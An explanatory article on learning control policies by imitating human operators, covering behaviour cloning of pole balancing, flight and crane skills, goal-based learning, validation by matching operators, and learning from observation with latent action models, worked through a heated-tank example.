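# Learning human preferences by watching operators work: imitation in industrial control and its failure modes

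## What does it mean to learn a job by watching an operator?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who already does it. In industrial control, that person is the operator, who runs a machine or process such as a furnace, a refinery unit or a vehicle. Engineers collect the readings the operator had and the actions they took, fit a mathematical rule to them, and let the rule run the equipment. The literature often calls such a rule a clone, or more plainly, a copy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists a small neural network from 1988 that learned to drive a vehicle among the first successes of imitation learning.

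Learning a job by watching an operator is attractive because people can often demonstrate a job that they could not write down as a program, and plants already log what operators do. But the log doesn't record what the operators were trying to achieve.

### What a plant records, and what its operators do

Most of the moment-to-moment control in a plant is automatic. A sensor measures something such as temperature, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the requested value), and an actuator such as a valve moves to close the gap. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term closed loop for a system whose output affects its input in a way that maintains the desired objective. The controller's actions therefore change the readings it acts on next. NIST uses the term manual mode when humans control the system completely,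 but a person who watches a thermometer and turns a valve is also closing a loop.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators are left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. They monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, observed this division of work at more than five oil refineries. The central unit of a refinery has around a thousand sensors and a few hundred actuators, and its control system runs thousands of simple loops. The operator can change a setpoint, set an output by hand, or switch the more advanced optimising software on and off. A minor incident can require anywhere from one corrective action to hundreds, spread over several hours.

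All of this ends up in the process historian, a database that most plants keep for compliance. According to Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, it contains signals from sensors and actuators, events and alarms, and an audit trail of whatever operators do through the control system, such as changing a setpoint, opening or closing a valve, or starting or stopping a machine. Emerson, which makes control systems, says its own product also stores laboratory data. The medium-sized power plant that Schmidt and colleagues worked with stores 8,000 signals and generates roughly 80 million events a year.

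Storing one temperature reading every half second produces more than 63 million values a year, according to the International Society of Automation (ISA). Plants therefore commonly filter out noise before storage and compress stretches where nothing changes. With exception reporting, as defined in Rockwell Automation's *Glossary terms*, the software passes on a reading only when the value has changed significantly. As a result, the historian's value for a given second may differ slightly from the one on the operator's screen.

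A larger gap is that the historian does not record what the operator is thinking. Bainbridge points out that operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Some come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing.

The historian also doesn't mark where one piece of work ends and another begins, so Schmidt and colleagues had to reconstruct the boundaries. They grouped interventions that were close together in time, then compared the sensor values just before each group with the plant's normal values to guess what had prompted the operator to act. They only wanted to produce a step-by-step guide for the next human operator, which an expert would check before use, but anyone who wants to train a model to imitate the operator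 has to do the same reconstruction. Each resulting stretch of the record is a demonstration, whether or not the operator meant to teach anyone.

### A heated tank

Suppose steam heats a tank of liquid, and an operator tries to hold the temperature at its setpoint. Write x for the deviation from the setpoint in degrees, positive when the tank is too hot. Write u for how far the operator moves the steam valve from its usual opening, in percentage points. By the next reading the deviation has become

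x' = x + 0.5u + disturbance

Each point of valve opening adds half a degree, and the disturbance is everything else, such as a batch of cold feed.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. This operator's policy is u = −0.8x, which means closing the valve by 0.8 points for every degree the tank is too hot. The 0.8 is the gain, which measures how strongly a controller reacts to a deviation. Ignoring disturbances, substituting this policy into the tank's equation gives x' = x − 0.4x = 0.6x. Each step shrinks the deviation to 60% of its previous size, so a tank that is 5 degrees too hot is 3 degrees too hot after one step, then 1.8, then about 1.1.

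A gain of 2 would remove the whole deviation in one step. A gain of 3 would overshoot, taking the tank from 5 degrees too hot to 2.5 too cold, then too hot again. Above 4, each swing would be bigger than the last. Bainbridge cites studies of real process operators that show a similar contrast. Experienced operators change the level of a process smoothly and with the fewest possible actions, while the process oscillates around the target under inexperienced operators.

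If we didn't know that the gain is 0.8, we would have only the log. The operator is human and does not follow the rule exactly.

| Reading | Deviation x (degrees) | Recorded valve move u (points) | What −0.8x would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | +4 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| 3 | +2 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 5 | −3 | +2.5 | +2.4 |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the operator's action from what the plant recorded at that moment. It needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the usual one is the squared error. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) writes it, for N recorded pairs of situation and action, as

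loss = (1/2N) × the sum of (predicted action − expert's action)²

For the tank, the prediction is −kx, and training means finding the k with the smallest loss. Calculus gives this k directly as the sum of the products of each x and its u, divided by the sum of the squared x values, with the sign reversed. The products add up to −44 and the squares to 55, so k = 44/55 = 0.8. The loss is 0.003 at this k and would be 0.058, about nineteen times as large, at 0.7 or 0.9.

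If the operator were perfectly consistent, a single reading would have been enough, since 4.0/5 gives 0.8. More generally, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) state in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* that if the expert really follows a linear rule, then with high probability it can be recovered from as many demonstrations as there are state variables. They also found that when demonstrations were few and noisy, the fitted policy often failed even to keep the system stable. In the tank example, if the only reading came when the deviation was 0.1 degrees and the operator happened to nudge the valve by half a point, the estimated gain would be 5, and a controller with that gain would swing the temperature further at every step. A well-controlled tank spends most of its time near such small deviations, where the log mostly records random variation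 in the operator's adjustments.

*On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) models the human expert as the table does, as a fixed gain plus noise that averages to zero, but acknowledges that a linear rule will generally be too simple for human behaviour. In practice, a neural network usually takes the place of the single number k. According to the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the fitting works on the same principle, and the "expert" can also be a slow but sophisticated control program that engineers want to replace with a faster copy. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) clone such a program for a nuclear reactor and warn that an accurate component does not guarantee a safe system.

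### Moves, results and objectives

The cloned tank controller has learned the operator's moves. It represents which valve position goes with each reading, but not which temperature is desirable. It could have learned two other things from the same person.

A learner can copy the results of an operator's actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word "observations" only for recordings that show the sequence of situations without the actions behind them. It treats learning from these recordings as a separate branch, commonly called imitation from observation. In the tank example, the table would have no valve column. The learner would see that the temperature tends to close 40% of its gap to the setpoint at each step, and would have to find valve moves that produce the same pattern.

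A system can also learn the operator's objective, expressed as a reward function that gives a numerical score to each situation or action. Control engineers more often write a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe copying behaviour as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and inferring the reward as learning "why". Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, expect the inferred reward to carry over better to new operating conditions than fitted behaviour does.

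As long as nothing changes, it hardly matters which of these the system has learned, because all of them can give u = −0.8x. Suppose, though, that the owner fits a smaller steam valve, which delivers a quarter of a degree per point instead of half a degree. Suppose also that inverse reinforcement learning had produced the cost x² + 0.9375u² per step, which penalises both a wrong temperature and large valve moves. On the old tank, the policy with the lowest average cost under this formula is exactly u = −0.8x. Once each learner is given the new valve's strength, their control rules differ.

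| What the system learned | Policy with the smaller valve | Deviation left after one step |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's moves | u = −0.8x | 80% |
| The operator's results | u = −1.6x | 60% |
| The inferred objective | u ≈ −0.91x | about 77% |

A controller that copies the operator's moves keeps making the same valve moves, which now correct the temperature half as well. One that copies the operator's results keeps the old temperature pattern but makes valve moves twice as large. One that pursues the operator's objective would compromise by moving the valve a little more than before and accepting a slower recovery.

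All of these approaches start from a person at work. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not need one, because engineers write the reward function themselves and the system finds a policy by trial and error, often over thousands or millions of steps. Osa and colleagues point out that this is natural for a game such as Go, where the score is unambiguous. Many jobs have no such score. Palan and colleagues give the example of a "comfortable" drive, which people can readily demonstrate but which is very hard to write as a formula. Even in the tank example, a formula that included only x², the squared temperature error, would omit the operator's restraint in moving the valve. The resulting controller would have a gain of 2 and would close the valve by 10 points for a deviation of 5 degrees, where the operator would have moved it 4.

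Trial and error is also poorly suited to live equipment, and Lin and colleagues cite the process industry's demand for safety and stability as a major reason reinforcement learning is little used there. They suggest cloning a first policy from the historian's plentiful data, then refining it by reinforcement learning. This avoids much of the dangerous exploration, but someone still has to supply the reward for the second stage.

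### The same actions, different purposes

Owners generally want good product and an intact tank for a reasonable amount of steam, rather than −0.8x itself, and they pay an operator because the operator's moves serve those ends. Behaviour cloning copies the moves without checking whether they serve those ends. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption that allows this, which is that the expert acts optimally and the demonstration shows the correct action. Palan and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the expert is trying in good faith to keep the deviations and the control moves small "in some sense".

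The tank's operator could have different reasons for removing only 40% of each deviation when a gain of 2 would remove all of it. Large valve moves might waste steam and wear out the valve. Or the product might spoil if its temperature changes too abruptly, and 40% per step is as fast as it can safely go. An operator with either reason would leave the same log, but the reason would matter with the smaller valve. An operator limiting valve movement would want something like the compromise of −0.91x, while one protecting the product could go straight to −1.6x, since the distance the valve travels doesn't matter for the product. More readings from the old tank would not help to choose between these explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the objective directly, but it has the same problem. Palan and colleagues note that even for linear systems, more than one cost function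 can lead to a given policy.

Krebsbach and Musliner describe a refinery trick known as the "foolie". In a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, a control loop measures the temperature in a vertical pipe, the riser, and adds hot catalyst when the riser cools. The loop is designed for a constant air supply. In one incident, a blower malfunction cut the combustion air by half and the riser cooled. With so little air, adding more catalyst would have cooled the riser further. The official procedure was for the operator to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint, so that the controller would treat the temperature as normal and leave the catalyst flow unchanged.

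The audit trail of such an incident contains a request for a colder riser, though the operator didn't want one. If a model were trained to imitate the operator on this stretch without air flow among its inputs, its training data would show a falling temperature followed immediately by a lowered setpoint. If the model then responded to a falling temperature the same way while the blower was working, it would hold back the hot catalyst that the riser needed.

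## How well have copies of operators worked in practice?

Since the 1960s, researchers have trained controllers on recordings of people. These controllers have balanced poles, flown simulated aircraft and moved simulated cranes. Many stopped working when the task changed slightly, and many attempts produced no working controller.

### Balancing a pole

The idea of copying an operator probably goes back to Donaldson (1964), who trained a machine on a person performing a balancing task. *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Suc and Bratko, 1999) credits Chambers and Michie (1969) with the first system to learn such a skill as a set of rules. Michie later coined the name "behavioural cloning" for the approach.

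The standard test was to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track by pushing the cart left or right. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie copied how people did this in 1990, and found that a copy can control the cart more smoothly than the person it was copied from.

A later experiment shows that operators may be unable to state the rule they follow, which is a reason to learn it from their behaviour instead. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko reports that eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw only four bars on a screen, which represented the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. Each student had 150 attempts on a simulator slowed by a factor of eight. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write their skill as a program. They produced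 several programs of around 30 lines, but none could complete the task, although control theory supplies a one-line solution. The students said that some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also relied on how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, which their programs could not do because they had access only to the current values.

One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later tried to copy his own control of the system. By then he knew what the system was, and he recorded two careful runs from opposite ends of the track to teach a learner. He gave the first ten seconds of each to a program that builds regression trees. A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings and ends in a formula for the action. With suitable settings, he got several trees that could perform the task.

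The tree that Bratko examined balanced the pole in a different style from Zalar's, though. Zalar typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the tree changed direction about five times as often. Its movements looked more like the textbook controller's than like his. The tree was good enough for anyone who only wanted the pole balanced, but it was a poor guide to how Zalar balanced it.

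### Learning to fly

In 1992 Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie moved from pole balancing to a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the set-up. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back towards the runway, lined up, descended and landed.

The simulator logged an event whenever the pilot changed a control. One flight could produce up to 1,000 events, and the whole experiment produced about 90,000. Each event recorded about 20 values, including the aircraft's angles, speeds, height and distance from the runway, along with the positions of the controls.

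Pairing each action with the situation that prompted it took some guesswork, because the log didn't record what the pilot was responding to. People need at least a second to react to something sudden, but pilots often prepare a response before the event happens. The researchers therefore matched each action with the aircraft's state a fixed time earlier and built the same delay into the autopilot.

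They also kept the three pilots' data separate, because people fly the same flight plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, another by repeatedly raising and lowering the nose. A single copy trained on both pilots' data would have had to fit two different techniques.

The learning program, C4.5, built decision trees, which work like regression trees but end in a choice of action. Each pilot's copy had 28 trees, one for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight. One pilot's tree for the take-off was very short. If the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the copy held the stick level; if it was lower and the aircraft was moving, the copy pulled back hard. Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually achieved.

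The trees could work together without any explicit link between them. In the long left turn, one tree banked the aircraft to a certain tilt, and another produced a coordinated turn by pulling the stick back whenever the aircraft was tilted, and further back for a steeper tilt.

The researchers wrote the rest of the autopilot by hand. Their code detected which stage the flight had reached, switched to the next set of trees and smoothed the movements of the controls. The copies had therefore learned how a pilot reacts during a turn or a descent, but not when to begin one.

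The researchers produced an autopilot for each of the three pilots, and a copy could fly the entire route, including the landing. This doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers used the simulator to choose the copies as well as to test them. To get trees that people could read, they cut back branches step by step until the tree could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that still worked.

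### Moving a container

Claude Sammut gives a practical reason for studying the cranes that load ships. The load swings on a rope, and traditional control theory cannot supply the best strategy. Some human operators do much better than others and better than automatic systems, so a port would like to copy its best operator.

Urbančič and Bratko studied this in 1994 with a simulated crane whose dimensions and masses matched those of real cranes in the Port of Koper in Slovenia. The operator had to move the trolley 60 units along its track and lengthen the rope from 20 to 32, as fast as possible and without leaving the load swinging at the end. The log contained the trolley's position and speed, the rope's angle and length, and the rates at which the angle and length were changing. It also contained the operator's two actions, the force on the trolley and the force along the rope.

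*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes six volunteers who learned to operate a crane without knowing that it was one. They saw six columns on a screen and had three minutes to bring all of them into marked target zones and keep them there for eight seconds. Each volunteer made 200 attempts over roughly eight to ten hours of practice. All six eventually succeeded, though one still felt very unsure. Their styles differed widely. Some drove fast and failed more often, while others avoided large swings and took longer.

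Bratko reports that attempts to turn the volunteers' own instructions into working control programs never succeeded. One operator's instructions included changing the force "a little before the next minimum" of an oscillation. Another person might learn to recognise that moment, but a program cannot execute the instruction.

Cloning the recordings worked some of the time. The copies were regression trees that turned the current readings into forces, and their main weakness was that the load still swung widely as the trolley approached its destination. For this reason, according to Suc and Bratko, the recordings of slow, cautious operators were by far the most useful. The fastest operator, whom a port would most want to copy, was the hardest to copy because this operator accelerated hard, accepted a big swing and then removed it with precisely timed movements that the trees could not reproduce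 well.

Suc and Bratko put the share of working copies among trees of this kind at "typically well below 50%", a figure that covers the field's experience rather than the 1994 crane study alone. A low yield is tolerable in a simulator, where researchers can generate dozens of trees and discard most of them. It is a bigger problem if a copy can only be tested by letting it move real containers.

### Brittle and hard to read

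Bratko reviewed experiments on pole balancing, light aircraft, F-16 fighters, cranes and electrical discharge machining, which shapes metal with sparks. Standard learning programs had produced successful copies of operators in all of these areas. But a given set of recordings was not guaranteed to yield a working copy, the copies performed poorly when the task changed, and they revealed little about the operator's strategy.

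Readability mattered because these researchers wanted to understand skill as well as reproduce it. An engineer who can read a rule can also find and correct unwanted habits in it. The short take-off rule was easy to read, but it was an exception. Bain and Sammut count 8,542 lines of code in the earlier method's program for the approach and landing, although the translation into code inflates the number somewhat.

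In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (1994), Michie and Camacho presented the flight-simulator work as a successful extension of pole balancing. In 1995, they published a note titled "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16 No. 2).

Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, were more critical. They said that the copies in both the 1992 and the 1994 flying experiments were not robust. They also argued that the copies were implausible as models of a pilot, because a copy has to store a control setting for every situation or range of situations, and they doubted that people do this in a complex task.

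Bain and Sammut made a related diagnosis, that the copies had no representation of the goal. In a situation outside the recorded experience, a copy could not work out which action would bring it back on course, and it could fail entirely. Adding noise during the recording sessions helped somewhat because it forced the operator to demonstrate more recoveries.

### Learning the goal separately from the skill

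The heated tank shows what a missing goal costs. Suppose the historian logged the raw temperature T, and the setpoint was 80 degrees throughout. The operator's policy then looks like this:

u = 64 − 0.8T

At 85 degrees this gives −4 points, as before. Now the owner asks for 90 degrees. When the tank reaches 90, the copy closes the valve by 8 points and starts to cool the tank back to 80. The number 80 doesn't appear in the rule because the fitting multiplied it by the operator's gain to get 64.

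Suppose instead that the copy learned two things separately: the operator wants 80 degrees and closes 40% of the remaining gap at each step, and one point of valve opening adds half a degree. Then only the target has to be replaced if the setpoint changes, and only the half-degree figure if someone installs a smaller valve.

Stirling had tried a version of this in 1995, with a method called CHURPS. An expert rated how strongly each control influenced each important quantity, from 0 to 1. A program used these ratings to work out which control to use for which deviation, including what to do if a control failed. CHURPS controlled a simulated steel rolling mill and flew the same simulated aircraft as the 1992 copies. Bain and Sammut judged its controllers smoother and more robust than the clones built up to then, but people had to supply much more information. They had to provide the influence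 ratings and specify the goals of every stage in detail, such as a bank of 25 degrees, plus or minus 2, in the left turn.

Bain and Sammut tried to get the same benefit from recordings with a method called GRAIL, which learned one set of rules for goals and another for effects. In the flight simulator, a goal rule might set how steeply the nose should point at a given height and distance from the runway. The effect rules described how quickly the nose rose or fell for each position of the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail. At each moment, the controller compared the desired angle with the actual one, calculated how fast the nose had to move, and looked up the elevator position that would produce that speed.

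| Stage of flight | Earlier method | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 221 lines of code, from 30 flights | 65 lines, from 1 flight |
| Approach and landing | 8,542 lines, from 30 flights | 680 lines, from 5 flights |

The difference in the number of flights overstates how much less data GRAIL needed. The earlier method recorded an example only when the pilot moved a control, whereas GRAIL took a sample about every 0.2 seconds, so its single take-off supplied 1,014 examples, compared with 1,804 for the earlier method. GRAIL's shorter program flew a reasonable approach to the runway but had not yet matched the earlier method at landing. Bain and Sammut hoped it would cope better with changed starting conditions, but said this still needed to be substantiated.

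Camacho and Brazdil got stronger results on a narrower task. They distinguished goals that end a manoeuvre from goals that must be maintained throughout it. In a level turn, for example, the pilot has to reach a final heading while holding the height, climb rate and bank angle. An earlier model of Camacho's had already improved the copy by giving it goals like these, but the copy was still much less robust than he wanted.

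The new model added a theory of how pilots correct errors. The pilot leaves the controls alone as long as the aircraft is close enough to the pilot's goals. When it drifts, the pilot makes a correction, waits to see the effect and corrects again if necessary. The copy therefore learned two separate decisions: whether to act, and how far to move the control from its current position. Separating them also dealt with an imbalance in the recordings. Samples in which the pilot changed nothing outnumbered the others by 36 to 1, so a program trained on all of them together would have learned mostly to do nothing. Camacho and Brazdil balanced the two kinds before training.

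The data came from 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, with goals that varied at random between turns. The copy flew all 90, a big improvement on the earlier record. But the test covered only one manoeuvre, the pilot was one of the two researchers, and half of the turns had supplied the training data. The new combinations of goals that the copy met were all within the range the pilot had already flown.

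On the crane, Suc and Bratko also stopped copying the operator's forces. They looked for an equation describing the path that the operator was trying to follow, and had the controller learn separately how the crane responds to force. From one run by the fastest operator, their program derived this rule for the speed that the trolley should have next, where X is its position and Φ the angle of the rope:

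desired speed = 0.902 − 0.0018X² + 0.090X + 0.050Φ

With the rope hanging straight, the desired speed starts at 0.9, rises to about 2 some 25 units along the track and falls to roughly zero at the destination, 60 units away. The last term damps the swing by speeding the trolley up as the rope angle increases and slowing it down as the angle decreases. All the other operators had found damping the swing hard, and an engineer can now read the successful operator's method from this single term.

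The resulting controller finished faster than the run it had learned from, after a manual correction. The rule learned from the recording alone had a slightly wrong goal for the rope, and would have stopped at 30.7 units instead of 32. Suc and Bratko could add the missing 1.3 because they knew where the load was supposed to end up.

In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) went furthest in separating goals from skills in work on flight. Their system learned the goals for each manoeuvre and the skill needed to reach them, allowing for the pilot's reaction time and habit of anticipating the next goal. It flew in turbulence in a more realistic simulation, and reused what it had learned on a route that included manoeuvres it had not seen. Isaac and Sammut concluded that their copies were robust, reusable and readable, the three qualities that critics had found missing.

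The goals in all of these systems are targets such as a heading, a bank angle or a trolley speed. The equivalent in the tank is "80 degrees, closing 40% of the gap each time". A copy that has learned this can be given a different target temperature, but it still contains no information about whether the 40% protects the product or the valve.

### Does matching the operator mean controlling the plant?

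A company that wants to sell a copy to a plant has to show that it works before it is allowed to control the equipment. The company can run the copy on old recordings and count how often its actions match the operator's, but Camacho and Brazdil's experiment is a reason to be careful with that number. They represented the pilot's rule in three ways and compared each version's predictions with turns that were not in its training data. Ailerons roll the aircraft, and elevators raise or lower its nose. Each cell gives the figure for the ailerons first, and lower is better.

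| Form of the copy | Wrong about whether to act | Error in the size of the correction | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with simple tests | 38.6%, 42.4% | 4.0, 2.1 | Flew all 90 turns |
| Tree with weighted sums of readings | 37.3%, 37.5% | 1.8, 1.5 | The most robust of the three |
| Logic program with linear equations | 37.3%, 37.1% | 1.6, 1.4 | Could not fly the 90 turns |

(The errors in the third column use a different scale for each control.)

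The logic program matched the pilot at least as well as the others on every measure, but it was the one that failed. Its equations fitted the recorded corrections closely, but in situations outside the recordings they could produce very large control movements, which made the aircraft unstable. The tree with simple tests was wrong about when to act around 40% of the time, yet it completed every turn. If a late correction lets the aircraft drift, a copy that responds sensibly to the drift can still correct it a moment later.

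In some uses, the goal is to match the human. Camacho and Brazdil cite Westland Helicopters, which used simulated pilots in its engineering simulations to predict the loads on a rotor. The engineers wanted to know the loads under an ordinary pilot, so a simulated pilot that flew better than a real one could have misled them. The owner of a chemical plant, by contrast, mainly wants good product and stable running.

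Since April 2022, NTT Communications, a Japanese telecommunications company, has sold a system that imitates chemical-plant operators. The company validated it by measuring how closely its actions matched the operators'. A close match is evidence that the system learned from the recordings, but it doesn't show how the plant would behave over hours or days if each of the system's actions influenced the next reading. NTT itself says that the system can hardly outperform the operators it learned from, which limits what a buyer can hope for. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as Yokogawa's, does not learn by matching a person, so it has no such built-in limit.

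Ebara, another Japanese company, has applied imitation to a waste-handling crane, where the system learns to recognise waste as operators do. This is a smaller task than learning the whole job, and engineers can check it more directly by comparing what the system and an operator identify in the same scene. But the comparison doesn't test how the crane handles the waste, so a system could recognise waste as well as an experienced operator and still pick up the wrong load.

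## What is missing when the recording shows results but not actions?

Simulators logged the control movements of the pilots and crane operators being copied, so a learner could pair each situation with an action. Plant records can be less complete, because the audit trail covers only what operators do through the control system. If someone turns a valve on a tank by hand, the plant's data historian records only the temperatures that follow. Video of a person at work has the same gap, since it shows hands and objects moving but not the commands a machine would need to produce the same motion.

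Imitation from observation has to work with recordings that show results but not actions. Researchers have tried inferring the missing actions, rewarding the learner for reproducing the recorded results, and having a program invent its own way to encode actions.

### Working out the missing actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, had the learner practise before it received any demonstration. It took random actions and stored the result of each one. It used this data to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive situations and estimates the action that led from one to the other. The learner then filled in the most likely action at every step of the expert's recording and trained a policy on the completed recording by ordinary behaviour cloning.

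Random practice may never reach the situations an expert passes through, so the method includes an optional loop. In this loop, the learner briefly runs its new policy, adds the results to its practice data, and refits both the inverse model and the policy.

Torabi and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car to a target point, moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target, and making a four-legged "ant" run. Practice took 1,000 steps for the pole and 500,000 for the ant, whose situation is described by 111 numbers and whose action by eight. The policies performed about as well as those of rival methods that had access to the expert's actions, except on the car task, where they did worse. Two of the rivals, which inferred a cost function and then learned by trial and error, needed at least 40 times as many steps in the simulator to perform as well. However,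 the experts were trained programs running in the same simulated bodies as the learner, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on recordings of people.

For the heated tank, an engineer who knows that each point of valve opening adds half a degree can write the inverse model down by rearranging the tank's equation:

u = (x' − x)/0.5

If the deviation falls from 5 degrees to 3, the formula gives −4 points, which matches the operator's action. If a batch of warm feed adds 1 degree during the same interval, the operator still closes the valve by 4 points, but the deviation only falls to 4 and the formula gives −2. The unseen 1-degree disturbance causes an error of 2 points in the inferred valve move. With the smaller valve, which is half as strong, the same disturbance would cause an error of 4 points.

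Over a long recording, such errors can cancel. If disturbances warm the tank as often as they cool it, whatever its temperature, a gain fitted to many inferred moves will be close to 0.8. The errors don't cancel if the disturbance depends on the temperature. Suppose the recorded tank is badly insulated and loses an extra tenth of a degree per step for every degree above the setpoint. The gap then shrinks by 50% at each step instead of 40%. Because the formula includes all of this cooling in the valve's effect, it gives a gain of 1, however long the recording is.

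A learner that had practised on the badly insulated tank would have allowed for the heat loss, but practising means moving a live steam valve at random, which few plant owners would accept. Torabi and colleagues suggest practising beforehand in a safer environment, which for a plant might be a simulator or a spare tank. The inverse model would then be only as accurate as that environment's resemblance to the recorded tank allowed. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes a later method that learns an inverse model and then improves on it with an occasional reward, which someone has to define.

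### Different actions with the same result

Even without disturbances, the temperatures may not reveal what the operator did. Suppose the tank also has a cooling-water valve, and write v for how far the operator opens it beyond its usual position:

x' = x + 0.5u − 0.5v

The operator can bring the tank from 5 degrees too hot to 3 by closing the steam valve 4 points, opening the cooling valve 4 points, or moving each valve 2 points. The temperature record is the same in all three cases. But closing the steam valve saves steam, while opening the cooling valve uses extra water without reducing steam use.

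If the learner moved both valves at random during practice, by similar amounts, a model trained to minimise the squared error would infer the average action of 2 points less steam and 2 points more cooling. This produces the right temperature while both valves work. If maintenance staff then shut off the cooling water, a copy trained on the inferred actions would still close the steam valve by only 2 points, and the tank would cool by 1 degree instead of 2. The engineer needs a measurement that differs between the possible actions, such as the flow of cooling water. More temperature readings from the same period would not help.

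### Rewarding the same results

A learner can also do without the operator's actions altogether. It tries its own actions, and a program rewards it for producing situations like those in the recording. Torabi and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Liu and others in which the reward at each time step depends on how close the learner's situation is to the demonstrator's at that step.

For the tank, the reward could be minus the squared difference between the learner's temperature and the recorded one. Suppose the recording goes from 5 degrees too hot to 3. From the same starting point, a learner that closes the valve by 10 points ends at 0 degrees too hot and earns a reward of −9. A learner that closes it by 4 points ends at 3 degrees too hot and earns 0, the highest possible reward. With the smaller valve, the learner would find the necessary larger move by trial and error, without anyone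 telling it how strong the valve was.

This reward also encourages the learner to copy the effects of disturbances. If a batch of cold feed lowered the temperature by 4 degrees halfway through the recording, the learner would get the most reward by cooling its own tank by 4 degrees at the same point, even though no cold feed had arrived there.

The 2017 method also assumes that the demonstrator and the learner can work at exactly the same pace. Its trial and error can start only once the demonstration is available, because the reward depends on the demonstration. Torabi and colleagues chose to infer actions partly to avoid this dependence, since their learner can practise once and then use the same inverse model for several tasks.

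### Inventing a code for actions

Most video comes without any record of actions, and the learner cannot practise where it was filmed. Latent action models are meant for this case. A latent action is a short list of numbers that a program generates to represent whatever happened between two frames.

A widely used version, LAPO, trains two networks together. The first receives two successive frames and compresses the difference between them into a list of numbers called a latent action. The second receives only the earlier frame and the latent action, and predicts the later frame. If the list is too short to hold a whole picture, and nothing moves except the person or robot, the most efficient use of the list is to represent what that person or robot did. A policy then learns to predict the latent action from the current frame. Finally, a small set of recordings with known actions is used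 to translate latent actions into real commands.

This reasoning fails when other things move. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses the simplest, linear version and finds that, under certain assumptions, it amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The data here are changes, some caused by the actions and some not. If a camera films the tank's thermometer while forklifts pass behind it, the forklifts change far more of the picture than the thermometer does, so a short latent action would mostly represent forklifts.

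*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much visual distractions hurt LAPO, using a simulated cheetah, walker, hopper and humanoid. The 5,000 recorded runs of each body had moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. At most 128 of each body's runs, about 2.5%, included the true actions. LAPO did worse than a policy that cloned only those labelled runs. A redesigned version roughly doubled LAPO's score, but was only slightly better than the clone.

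Using the known actions earlier helped much more. Nikulin and colleagues used them while the program was learning its code, as well as for the final translation. The resulting policies reached 44% of the score of a clone trained on the true actions from all the runs. But when the unlabelled footage came from the other three bodies, the method did no better than cloning the labelled runs alone, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train robots on video of people.

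Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, tried to remove the irrelevant motion. They used an existing image-segmentation program to outline the robot in each frame, and counted prediction errors only inside the outline, so encoding the background in the latent action no longer reduces the error. They tested this on the same four bodies and on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the table, 100% is the performance of the expert that produced the recordings, and each cell gives the result for a plain scene, then a distracting one.

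| Method | Four moving bodies (score) | Robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24%, 8% | 85%, 64% |
| LAPO with the robot outlined | 49%, 36% | 83%, 83% |
| Known actions used while inventing the code | 61%, 57% | 73%, 78% |

The outline recovered most of what LAPO had lost, and it required no known actions until the final translation. On the four moving bodies, though, supplying 128,000 known actions still gave better results. Fechner and colleagues also acknowledge that the distractions were artificial. In a film of a garment worker, someone would have to decide whether to outline only the hands or also the cloth, which moves mainly because of the hands.

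First-person video adds another problem, because the whole picture shifts when the person wearing the head camera turns to look at something. According to *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), latent actions trained on such video tend to represent the camera's movement.

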